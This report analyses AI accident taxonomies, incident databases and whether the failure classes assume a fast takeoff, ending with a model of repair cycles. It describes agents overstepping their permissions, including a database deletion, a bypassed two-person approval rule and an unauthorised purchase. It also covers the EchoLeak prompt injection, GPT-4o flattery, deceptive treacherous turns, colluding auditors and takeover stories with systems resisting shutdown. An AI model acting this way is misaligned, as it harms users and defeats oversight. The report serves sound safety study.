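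Safety researchers had developed similar criticisms long before machine learning was common. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, which Perrow called complex interaction. They are also tightly coupled, which means one event follows another with little slack, so a small failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled and a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

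In Perrow's theory, an added safety device is also one more part that can interact with the others. Uber's one-second wait, meant to protect against false alarms, delayed the response to a real hazard. Still, the Tempe crash is not a very good example of a normal accident, because it was easy to foresee that someone watching a mostly successful machine for hours would look away.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits better. A coding agent was doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS and used an access token meant for managing domain names. The token also gave it authority to delete live data, though this was not apparent. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's main database and all the backups stored with it. The token's hidden authority was a complex interaction, and the speed of the deletion left no slack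 in which to intervene.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes a system as layers of controllers, from regulators and managers down to operators and software. Each layer gives instructions to the one below and needs feedback on whether they are working. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even if every component works as designed. A controller can create danger by failing to take a needed action, taking an action in the wrong circumstances, acting too early or too late, or stopping an action too soon or continuing it too long.

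Applied to Tempe, her approach gives the following picture.

| Controller | What it failed to do | Nearest technical class |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Predict the pedestrian's path and brake in time | Robustness and specification |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | Oversight |
| Uber's managers | Review the operators' behaviour and keep a second person in the car | None |
| State of Arizona | Examine safety plans before allowing tests | None |

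Raji and Dobbe find that the 2016 list omits the kinds of failure in the last two rows. One could also call these oversight failures, but "oversight" would then cover everything from watching the road to state law, and would be too broad to help identify a fix.

System safety has the opposite weakness. Investigators can trace almost any accident to a manager who might have been stricter or a regulator who might have asked more questions, and the theory provides no natural stopping point. It also offers little guidance on how to make a neural network recognise a woman with a bicycle.

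### Tesla, Netflix and Watson

The second car crash that Raji and Dobbe discuss supports their argument well. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into a truck that was crossing the highway. The car did not slow down, warn the driver or apply its emergency brake. What researchers call safe interruptibility was present and working, since the driver could have interrupted the system at any moment, but he did not do so. The NTSB found that he relied on Autopilot too much and did not understand its limits, and that Tesla's method of checking his attention through the steering wheel was ineffective.

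A gridworld experiment can test whether an agent leaves its off switch alone, but not whether a person will press the switch after months of not needing to.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is a less convincing test of the taxonomy. Subscribers sued Netflix for exposing private records in a contest to improve its recommendations. The harm came from a company's decision about data, whereas a side effect in the 2016 sense comes from what an agent does to its surroundings. Raji and Dobbe argue that a company can know that a system harms other people and go ahead because it benefits. In that case "unintended" may be the wrong word, and a better objective function won't help if the company doesn't want one. The same applies to poorly paid workers who label disturbing material for training, and who are harmed before there is a finished system that could have an accident.

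Raji and Dobbe chose a cancer adviser that used IBM's Watson as their example of scarce oversight. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for clinical experience. US regulators then approved a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The program closed without any physician being confident enough to use it on actual patients.

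This case only partly matches the 2016 description. The substitute left out something important, but the obstacle was the law rather than the cost of frequent checks. The doctors' distrust also prevented an accident. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks are a poor fit for machine learning, and note that IBM had more success with genetic data, which is plentiful and consistently structured.

### A research agenda or an explanation?

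A defender of the 2016 taxonomy can reply that Amodei and colleagues meant to list the problems researchers still had to solve to reduce accidents in machine learning systems, not to provide a tool for investigating crashes. A list of open problems for computer scientists can leave out staffing decisions at Uber. On this view, Raji and Dobbe have shown that the list is incomplete as an account of accidents, which Amodei and colleagues could accept.

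I think this reply is mostly right, but it doesn't cover every use of the classes. CSET offered its version to governments as an account of how AI accidents happen, and a government that knows only three technical classes may fund better algorithms and neglect inspections. The reply also holds only if researchers can tell which technical problems matter without studying accidents. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to check their list of problems against real cases. The Tesla crash, for instance, suggests that researchers should pay as much attention to how to keep a supervisor alert as to whether an agent will allow an interruption.

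### How incident databases record causes

Checking the categories against real accidents requires many cases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects news reports of harm and near misses involving AI, and held more than 1,200 incidents by late 2025. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor designed a system called Goals, Methods and Failures for recording technical causes in the database. They label each incident with the AI system's goal, the methods behind it and the failures that led to harm.

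The coder starts with what is known about an incident and infers the rest. In the worked example, Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal was clearly translation. From expert knowledge and earlier translation incidents, such as one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", the coder infers that the method was probably a neural network. The coder identifies two possible failures in the same way, biased data and too little training data for Arabic dialects. The coder attaches each label to a passage in the news report and marks the label as "known" or "potential".

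Coders marked 51% of the labels in the first 41 incidents as only "potential", even though goals are nearly always easy to identify. If all the goal labels were certain, about 61% of the method and failure labels would be uncertain. The average incident had 3.78 technical causes, so a database that allowed only one would force coders to leave most of them out. None of the labels in the translation example addresses why police relied on a machine translation to arrest a man.

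Coders using the causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository don't have to guess about the technology, because they record only the entity, intent and timing. The Uber crash is still hard to classify by entity and timing. A human and an AI both caused it, and testing a car on a public road arguably counts as both before and after deployment.

CSET's newer scheme sits between these two. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 incidents and identified six ways in which AI leads to harm. In three of them somebody intends the harm: a developer builds a harmful system, a user misuses a harmless one, or an attacker interferes with it. The others are closer to accidents:

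- AI failure, in which the system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results;
- failure of human oversight, in which the people working with the system don't catch or overrule its mistakes;
- integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where and how people use it.

One oversight failure involved a language test for immigrants to the UK. The testing company used voice recognition to detect people who had sent someone else to take the test, and the software flagged 97% of recordings. As a safeguard, two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but employees still rejected more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas based on the results.

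Integration harm is the hardest to fit into the technical classes. Chicago's police installed microphones that detect gunfire and sent officers to about 70 alerts a day. Dispatches doubled, and officers then reached emergency callers more slowly. Even with perfectly accurate detection, the department would have had the same number of officers to answer alerts and emergency calls. Another of Hoffmann's cases is easier to fit. Starbucks used a scheduling program that predicted customer traffic but disregarded employees' need for regular hours. The program's objective lacked a term for that need, so "specification failure" describes the case well.

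Hoffmann then drew a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. This gives some support for studying technical failures, though the definition of AI failure is very broad and the database over-represents stories that attract journalists. In another 48 incidents, it was unclear from the reports whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one. When intent was doubtful in other ways, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence against it, which tends to increase the number of apparent accidents.

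### Agreement between coders

A classification is of little use for counting if two people sort the same incident differently. Neither Pittaras and McGregor nor Hoffmann give a figure for agreement between coders. Wang and colleagues do, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction for chance matters because most kinds of failure are rare. If a label applies to 6% of incidents, two people who assigned it at random at that rate would agree on about 89% of incidents. If they agreed on 97% instead, kappa would be about 0.73.

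Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the different kinds of failure. It was 0.85 for deciding which of 50 candidate incidents to include. These are good scores, but the two coders had revised the definitions together over more than sixteen rounds, so people who hadn't helped write the codebook might agree less. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two coders who rely on the same mistaken newspaper article will make the same mistake.

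### What investigators need to know about agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public reports contain too little detail to explain failures of AI agents. They describe three kinds of factor that can cause these failures, drawing on methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation.

System factors are development decisions that affect every use of the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles information. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive error" as a tool for analysis and don't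 claim that agents think like people.

The main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The contextual factor was the email, and the system factor was that the surrounding software filtered neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Google DeepMind's 2025 distinction between mistakes and misalignment depends on this kind of difference, but the public record on EchoLeak doesn't show which occurred.

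To answer this question, investigators would need logs of what the agent received and did, any reasoning it wrote down, and records of changes to the system. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep these and show the sensitive parts to investigators on request. Some of this information may be deleted before an investigation starts. Anthropic, for example, normally stores inputs and outputs for 30 days.

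More detail can also separate accidents that look the same in a database. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example in which one self-driving vehicle crashes twice, once after another vehicle brakes unexpectedly and once after it misreads a stop sign. A coarse scheme might classify both as collisions caused by distributional shift, although they need different fixes.

Even complete records may not show what caused an accident. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI had full access to the system but could only hypothesise that several changes, which had looked beneficial separately, had caused the problem in combination. This hypothesis fits Perrow's account of accidents that arise from interactions between parts of a system.

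### A taxonomy from 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues instead started with a large number of reports that gave little detail. They searched 3,754 records from the AIID and a similar archive, AIAAIC, for agent products, the archives' "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and found 979 candidates. They then removed 29 duplicates and 255 cases that did not involve a real failure between an agent and people, leaving 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

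They then described what had gone wrong in a random 200 incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and tested and revised the groups until the definitions stopped changing. This produced twelve kinds of failure, and an incident can have several. They also recorded whether a person took part in each step (low autonomy, 453 incidents) or the agent acted on its own between check-ins (high autonomy, 242 incidents).

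| Stage | Failure | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During use | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| During use | People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| During use | People can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| During use | People can't easily pause or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| During use | It goes beyond what they asked | 261 | 91 |
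| After an error | Nobody notices in time | 152 | 38 |
| After an error | People notice but have no time to act | 60 | 54 |
| After an error | They try to stop it and fail | 42 | 17 |
| After an error | They can't undo the damage | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Its behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| Over time | Its permissions spread to new purposes | 44 | 28 |
| Over time | People come to depend on it | 54 | 5 |

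All twelve occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. In a low-autonomy case of spreading permissions, Microsoft Copilot returned copies of code that its owners had since made private. In a high-autonomy case, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug. Those rights let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes, and it took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

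Wang and colleagues conclude that the harm an agent can do depends heavily on how people set it up. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the setup had only let it report prices, the same misunderstanding would have led to a list of prices instead of a purchase. Their conclusion is close to Leveson's view, and it means that testing a model alone will miss some accidents.

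The researchers sampled 280 of the 2,775 rejected records to see what their searches had overlooked. Twenty-three belonged in the study, which suggests that the researchers had missed roughly 230 relevant incidents, about a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a thirteenth category. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a sample of 23 could by chance contain no examples of a category that covers a tenth of the missed incidents.

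The counts reflect what journalists reported, not how often agents fail. Most high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so comparing autonomy levels partly means comparing older products with newer ones. The larger limitation for anyone repairing a model is that the twelve categories describe what people could see, stop or undo, but don't identify whether the agent had a bad objective or met an unfamiliar input.

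### One crash under three schemes

The Tesla crash in Florida shows how much the choice of scheme matters. Wang and colleagues use it as an example of dependency. The other two rows of the table apply the published definitions.

| Scheme | How it classifies the crash | Repair it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | AI failure and failure of human oversight | Better detection, and better checks on the driver | Why either one failed |
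| Ezell and colleagues' factors | System: a weak check on attention. Context: a truck crossing the highway. Cognitive error: not observing the truck | Change the attention check and train on crossing vehicles | The driver's growing habit of trusting the car |
| Wang and colleagues' failures | Dependency on the agent, at high autonomy | Keep drivers involved during months of trouble-free use | Why the car did not detect the truck |

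The evidence for the last row is unusually good. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the final trip, during which the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. A coder who had only a news report that a car on Autopilot had hit a truck would probably have recorded only an AI failure.

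## Do the categories assume a fast takeoff?

The idea that these classes belong to a sudden takeoff comes from the argument that first made many people take AI accidents seriously. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined a claim about faulty goals with a claim about speed, and many people who went on to work in AI safety learned the two together. One of them was Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview, he summarises the argument in roughly four steps:

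1. Somebody builds an AI system about as capable as a person.
2. A far more capable system follows very soon, because the earlier one can run on more computing power or improve its own program.
3. The new system pursues a goal, and most goals that people might give it differ subtly from what they want.
4. To reach its goal, the system seizes resources and stops people from switching it off.

In the usual, deliberately silly illustration, a factory tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible, and the system takes everyone's wealth to make more of them. Its objective, like that of the robot that breaks the vase, leaves out nearly everything else that people care about. The objective would be just as faulty in a machine that could at worst jam the production line. Step 3 therefore describes a specification failure, which can occur without steps 1 and 2. Those steps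 explain why the system has so much power and why people have so little time to correct its goal.

### What the jump adds to the argument

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) separates the book's focus on faulty goals, its assumption of a discontinuity, and its conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. He traces three intermediate claims to the discontinuity: that one system could gain decisive power, that people could not solve the problem by trial and error, and that a system would hide its aims until it could act on them.

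Decisive power, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", means enough power to overcome all opposition. To get it, a system must surpass humans and be far ahead of every other AI system. If progress is gradual, rival systems will usually be close behind. AI Impacts thinks this outcome arguably requires a large discontinuity, so planning for it matters only to the extent that such a jump is likely.

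But a large lead can also come from very fast, smooth growth. Suppose one project is a year ahead of its rivals. If capability doubles every year, its system is twice as capable as theirs, and if capability grows a hundredfold every year, its system is a hundred times as capable. Whether a project could keep a year's lead at the faster pace depends on how quickly others copy it. If copying speeds up as much as research does, a year's lead becomes as hard to keep as a much longer lead is today. If research speeds up more than copying, the leader can widen its lead without any jump in capability.

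The claim about trial and error depends more directly on a jump in ability. In a gradual takeoff, AI stays near each level of ability long enough for people to use the systems, see small accidents and correct the faults. Adamczewski thinks a moderate discontinuity could lead to accidents that kill thousands of people, but that only a very strong one could produce a single moment in which AI causes an existential catastrophe.

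Readers of his essay doubted that gradual progress would be enough. One objected that people might see a fault without being able to fix it, and might keep using the system because it works well enough while it is weak. Another was confident only that a takeoff of 200 years would be slow enough, and imagined decades of worsening accidents, during which some countries ban the research and others accelerate it, until one accident is catastrophic. People get several attempts in both cases, so neither reply restores the original claim, but the replies do show that people can fail repeatedly without a discontinuity.

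The third claim, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", is that a system behaves well while it is weak and reveals its real aims once nobody can stop it. Adamczewski argues that without a jump, people would first see less capable systems try to deceive them and fail. Garfinkel agrees, and mentions a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be handling the object.

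However, this depends on systems going through a stage when they deceive people clumsily. Suppose one AI system runs a factory and another audits it. A short-sighted pair might fake a good quarterly report and get caught. If both systems plan far ahead from the start, they may realise that auditors would eventually find the fraud, and wait until they are more powerful. Nobody would then see a clumsy attempt, even if general ability rose smoothly throughout. Systems could also skip that stage through a discontinuity.

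Later writers dropped the assumption of a discontinuity but kept the concern about faulty goals. Christiano and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, argue that if AI systems run much of the economy before anyone knows how to align them, human values will gradually lose influence over the future. This only requires AI systems to be more capable than people. No single system has to be far ahead of the rest. Adamczewski observes that the newer arguments are generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that Christiano and Grace seem to leave open whether the result would count as an existential catastrophe.

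Expecting a jump can also matter even if none happens. One reader pointed out that countries race to build AI because they think a sudden gain would benefit whoever achieves it first.

### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

"Fast takeoff" often combines two different jumps, which Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) calls "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath". In a sudden emergence, the world goes from having only AI systems with little effect on it to having one with roughly human abilities, within perhaps a day or a month. An explosive aftermath is a jump from that system to a vastly more capable one. The online wiki entry *Sudden emergence* says that it is often unclear which of the two jumps people mean by "hard takeoff".

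Either jump can happen without the other. As Garfinkel remembers it, *Superintelligence* doesn't directly discuss how likely a sudden emergence is, although writers have discussed the aftermath extensively. *The Problem*, a more recent argument that the danger is extreme, claims that systems with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. That claim is about the aftermath, so it is compatible with a long, gradual approach to human-level generality.

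Garfinkel finds gradual progress more plausible. Each year AI systems can do more of the tasks people do, and individual systems become more general. The first system that can do everything a person can might already be far better than people at most tasks, and many other powerful systems might exist by then. He also cites Eric Drexler, a colleague who argues that very general systems may never be that important, because specialised ones often perform better.

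Howie Lempel, the interviewer, suggested that a feedback loop might begin once one system contributed more to AI research than all the others combined. Garfinkel replied that some jump must already have happened for one system to be so far ahead.

He puts the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10%. He gives at least a one-in-three chance that technological and economic change will eventually become radically faster, but if it does, he puts the chance that the transition takes two years or less below 5%. He says the figures are not robust and calls one of them "somewhat made up". Still, he takes very fast change seriously without expecting it to begin abruptly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano, whose view is similar, as expecting AI that produces 50% annual economic growth years before AI that produces 100%.

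The main arguments for a sudden emergence are these:

- Relatively few generations and genetic changes separate ancestors who made crude tools from people who travelled to the moon.
- A single insight might turn weak AI into very capable AI.
- Developers may already be close to the amount of computing power that the human brain uses, so there may be little time left for gradual progress.

Garfinkel says he hasn't seen thorough versions of these arguments, so he gives more weight to the usual pattern of gradual progress in technology. He has been criticized for undervaluing arguments because nobody has written them up properly, which is a fair criticism, since an undeveloped argument can still be right. The historical pattern is also disputed. A commenter on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* reports looking at 50 technologies and finding large discontinuities in far more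 than 5% of them, though one example, the printing press, is marked as probably wrong. This count may not contradict AI Impacts' finding that large discontinuities are rare, because the two may define them differently.

One part of the idea of sudden emergence, that AI has little effect on the world before the jump, has become hard to defend since 2020. Coding agents now do tasks that take people hours, and one has taken a large company's cloud service offline. A jump from today's systems remains possible.

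Garfinkel also objects to the idea that people must work out how to give AI the right goals by some deadline. He argues that, in practice, the same work often gives a machine both its goal and its ability. The metal strip in a thermostat, for example, makes it act as if it wants a steady temperature and also lets it keep the temperature steady. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting more or less at random and acquires goals and skills together. If that is generally true, designers should often notice a bad goal while they are still developing the system. The CoinRun agent is a partial counterexample, because its behaviour during training did not show that it had learned the wrong goal.

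### Accidents without superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues based their 2016 taxonomy on the view that people could discuss accidents without bringing in superintelligence. To use its classes, an investigator has to know what the designers wanted, which objective they wrote down, how often they could check the system's behaviour and what data they trained it on, none of which depends on how capable AI will be next year.

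Amodei and colleagues expect accidents to become more of a problem as AI advances. They name three trends that could amplify this: wider use of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. For example, side effects are more likely in a complex environment, and an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. These trends concern what systems can do and what people let them do, so the same agent in the same environment would be equally dangerous whether the field took two years or fifty to build it. Amodei and colleagues also say the problems can exist without any of the three trends, and they expect their research to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

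Accidents that have already happened are good evidence that the classes are independent of takeoff speed, whereas the intent behind the classes doesn't prove it. The Uber crash alone involved failures of robustness, specification and oversight, and it happened without any AI takeoff.

The classes could fit today's systems and still stop applying in one kind of takeoff. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so this can only be tested on hypothetical cases.

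### Seven stories about losing control

In 2021 two researchers compared seven well-known accounts of AI takeover, which they defined as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions about the future. For each account, they recorded whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and whether the misalignment is outer (the training objective is wrong) or inner (the system has learned some other goal).

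| Story | Main source | Sudden jump? | Systems in control | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Yes | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Critch | Yes | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Christiano | No | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Christiano | No | Many | Outer |
| Production web | Critch | No | Many | Outer |
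| What failure looks like, part 2 | Christiano | No | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Kokotajlo | No | One | Outer or inner |

The two stories by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, come closest to a controlled comparison. In the flash economy story, a breakthrough makes several AI systems superintelligent within months. Each runs much of an industry and tries to maximise production and exchange. In the first year, many people get free housing and food. By the second, people depend on the systems completely and can no longer stop them. The systems eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

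The production web ends in much the same way but without a jump. *TASRA* (2023), by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes it in detail. Companies buy software that advises managers, and the managers find that it can do their jobs. Fully automated companies undercut the others and increasingly trade with one another, because they can make deals faster than people can. Eventually they can supply everything they need themselves. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them, and by the time they find out, everyone depends on the companies too much to shut them down.

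The production objective causes the harm in both stories. A specification failure can therefore occur with or without a sudden jump.

Christiano's stories show the same for slow takeoffs with different faults. In part 1 of "What failure looks like", people train AI systems to reduce reported crime or increase reported satisfaction, and the systems get steadily better at improving the reports. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by adding sensors and changing the rewards. This works for a while, but later systems can control everything the sensors record.

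In Part 2 of "What failure looks like", the systems instead learn a goal unrelated to their training objective, such as avoiding shutdown, and they follow people's instructions while they are weak. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail. This puts other systems in conditions increasingly unlike their training, so they fail as well, and people are left with powerful systems they can't get rid of. The story therefore combines inner misalignment with distributional shift. In all three of Christiano's stories, people also lose the ability to judge or correct the systems, which is an oversight failure.

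In Kokotajlo's story, progress is much faster than it is today but has no sudden jump. One AI system buys more computing hardware and invests more in improving itself than its competitors do, and its lead grows until it can defeat all opposition. If this story is coherent, an AI system could gain decisive power without a sudden jump in progress.

The last three columns have two possible values each, which makes eight combinations, and the stories cover seven of them. The missing one is a sudden jump that leaves many systems with inner misalignment. It is also possible, since the systems in the flash economy could have learned goals of their own instead of the production objective. So we can't infer the speed of the takeoff from the type of misalignment, or the type from the speed.

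### What invented cases cannot prove

A story can show that a combination makes sense, but not that it is likely, because writers can combine almost anything that isn't contradictory. These seven stories became well known because people found them useful or striking, so they are not a representative sample of possible futures.

Classification also involves some interpretation, and the researchers who compared the stories warned that they might have misread some of them. For example, they describe the production web's objective as something like maximising output. In the version that Critch and Russell published later, each company pursues a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which its software has learned by imitating business leaders. The story doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the software copied the leaders' aims accurately. If it did, people chose the wrong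 thing to imitate, and the misalignment is outer. If it learned something slightly different, the misalignment is at least partly inner.

Inner and outer misalignment are defined without reference to takeoff speed, but they can still be related to it in practice. Gradual scenarios usually rely on strong competition between companies or countries to explain why people keep deploying systems that have already caused accidents, while sudden ones rely on it much less. A slow takeoff might also make inner misalignment more common by giving it more time to arise while people are fixing outer misalignment.

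Opinion surveys show what researchers expect, though they can't settle how common each combination would be. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each cause was. On average, the researchers gave 16% to a brain-in-a-box superintelligence, 18% to part 1 of Christiano's "What failure looks like", 16% to part 2, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to other causes. They therefore gave the two gradual misalignment scenarios together about twice the probability of the sudden one.

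### Sorting by stage of development

Some taxonomies include timing, but this need not mean takeoff speed. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy, as *TASRA* describes it, records whether danger arises intentionally, by mistake or from a system's environment, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Deployment is a stage in the life of one system. A programmer can make a mistake before deployment whether AI as a whole is advancing slowly or quickly, so these classes don't assume a takeoff speed either.

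Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger instead sort possible catastrophes by whether they occur before an AI system begins to improve itself, during its takeoff, or after it has gained control. This comes closer to assuming a fast takeoff, because the second class is empty unless a takeoff happens. But that class would include failures during a takeoff of any speed, whether it lasted three days or thirty years.

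Such a scheme is useful for deciding which dangers to prepare for at each level of AI. It is less useful for finding causes, because a faulty reward could belong to any stage, depending on when the harm occurs.

### Sorting by responsibility

Critch and Russell organise *TASRA* around accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. These questions form a decision tree, like those that safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a machine can fail. However, covering every case isn't enough to make a taxonomy useful. Critch and Russell point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every risk but teach nobody anything.

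In the first of the paper's six types, nobody in particular is responsible for the technology that does the harm. The paper's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people reversed the damage.

They also imagine a program that predicts whether a person is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom then turn to theft. Police use the same program to decide whom to investigate. The resulting arrests make the predictions seem correct, so the same people find it even harder to get work. This would take far longer than the flash crash, but both belong to the same type because no single institution is responsible.

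The production web also belongs there, and the flash economy probably does too. Sorting by accountability therefore puts a gradual story and a sudden one in the same class. It also covers harms that technical classes describe poorly. For example, each trading program in 2010 might have been doing exactly what its owner wanted. But it does little to help an engineer decide whether to change the objective or the training data.

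### Sorting by severity and persistence

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research sort losses of control by outcome. They consider severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost.

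They propose three classes:

- "Deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Examples include the agent that bought expensive eggs without permission, and a coding agent that deleted a company's database.
- "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

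Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a threshold that the US government used to identify national-level events. On their logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, this amount scores 62, and human extinction, which they put at $550 trillion, scores 100. The upper 38 points therefore cover a nearly 400,000-fold difference in cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into the bounded class and four into the strict class.

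Severity and persistence are distinct, but Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both because the published scenarios contain little information about persistence. Each scenario therefore gets the same score on both axes, and the graph in effect has only one dimension. If a disaster that ends within an hour and a less severe problem that lasts for years had the same cost, they would appear at the same point on the graph.

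None of the three definitions mentions takeoff speed. Persistence depends partly on how long people need to stop a harmful process, but that is the duration of one event. An AI system could cause a months-long blackout during a fast or a slow takeoff.

The classes also don't correspond to technical causes. Stix and colleagues name both misalignment and "pure malfunctions" as possible triggers for a loss of control. The same faulty objective might cause a deviation in a weak system and a bounded loss of control in a stronger one with more access. An investigator would then have to reclassify the fault even though the objective hadn't changed.

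Stix and colleagues add that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when people lost control. This makes it harder to sort accidents by stage. In the production web, for example, people might still appear to be in charge long after they could no longer stop the companies.

### Where speed enters a definition

Each class can be checked by asking what an investigator would need to know to apply it.

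| Class | What the investigator needs to know | Does the definition depend on takeoff speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification failure, including outer misalignment from a badly written objective | What the designers wanted and what objective they wrote | No |
| Robustness failure, including goal misgeneralisation | The objective, the training conditions and the conditions in use | No |
| Oversight failure in training | Whether people could judge the behaviour well and often enough | No |
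| Oversight failure in operation | Whether people could notice a fault and act in time | No, but it can depend on how fast the system acts |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Who created and deployed the technology | No |
| Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss of control | The damage and how hard it was to contain | No |
| Failure during takeoff | What stage AI development had reached | It requires a takeoff, but not a particular speed |
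| Flash economy or brain in a box | How the whole scenario unfolded | Yes, because both require a sudden jump |

Among the technical classes, oversight in operation comes closest to assuming a fast takeoff. OptiVolt, for example, acted too fast for its operators, but that is the speed of one program rather than of AI progress. Deceptive alignment requires a system capable enough to work out what its training rewards. People could mistake this for a requirement about speed, but the system could reach that level suddenly or over many years.

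Only the last row of the table includes speed in its definition, and that row contains whole scenarios rather than causes of accidents. Without the sudden jump, the flash economy scenario becomes the production web scenario, but its specification failure is still classified the same way.

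## How does takeoff speed change the danger from each kind of failure?

Takeoff speed affects how many chances people get to correct a wrong reward, but not whether the reward is wrong. It also affects how much the world changes between testing and use, how far AI systems surpass their supervisors, and how many powerful systems operate at once. A slower takeoff helps with most of these problems, though not equally, and makes a few worse.

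### A simple model of repair

A repair cycle is the time people need to notice a flaw, find its cause and fix it. Suppose that they succeed with probability p in each cycle, and that they complete n cycles before failures become irreversible. If the cycles are independent, the flaw survives with probability

(1 − p)^n

This model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. The table uses six-month cycles and compares a visible flaw with a hidden one. People catch the visible flaw, such as a robot's habit of breaking vases, with probability 0.4 per cycle. They catch the hidden flaw, such as a wrong goal that produces good behaviour in nearly every test, with probability 0.05 per cycle.

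| Length of takeoff | Cycles | Visible flaw survives | Hidden flaw survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 1 year | 2 | 36% | 90% |
| 2 years | 4 | 13% | 81% |
| 4 years | 8 | 2% | 66% |
| 10 years | 20 | Under 0.01% | 36% |

Stretching the takeoff from six months to four years lowers the visible flaw's chance of survival by 58 percentage points and the hidden flaw's by 29, so over that range speed matters more for flaws that people can see. Beyond four years, the visible flaw's chance of survival has almost no room to fall, while the hidden flaw still has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving a decade.

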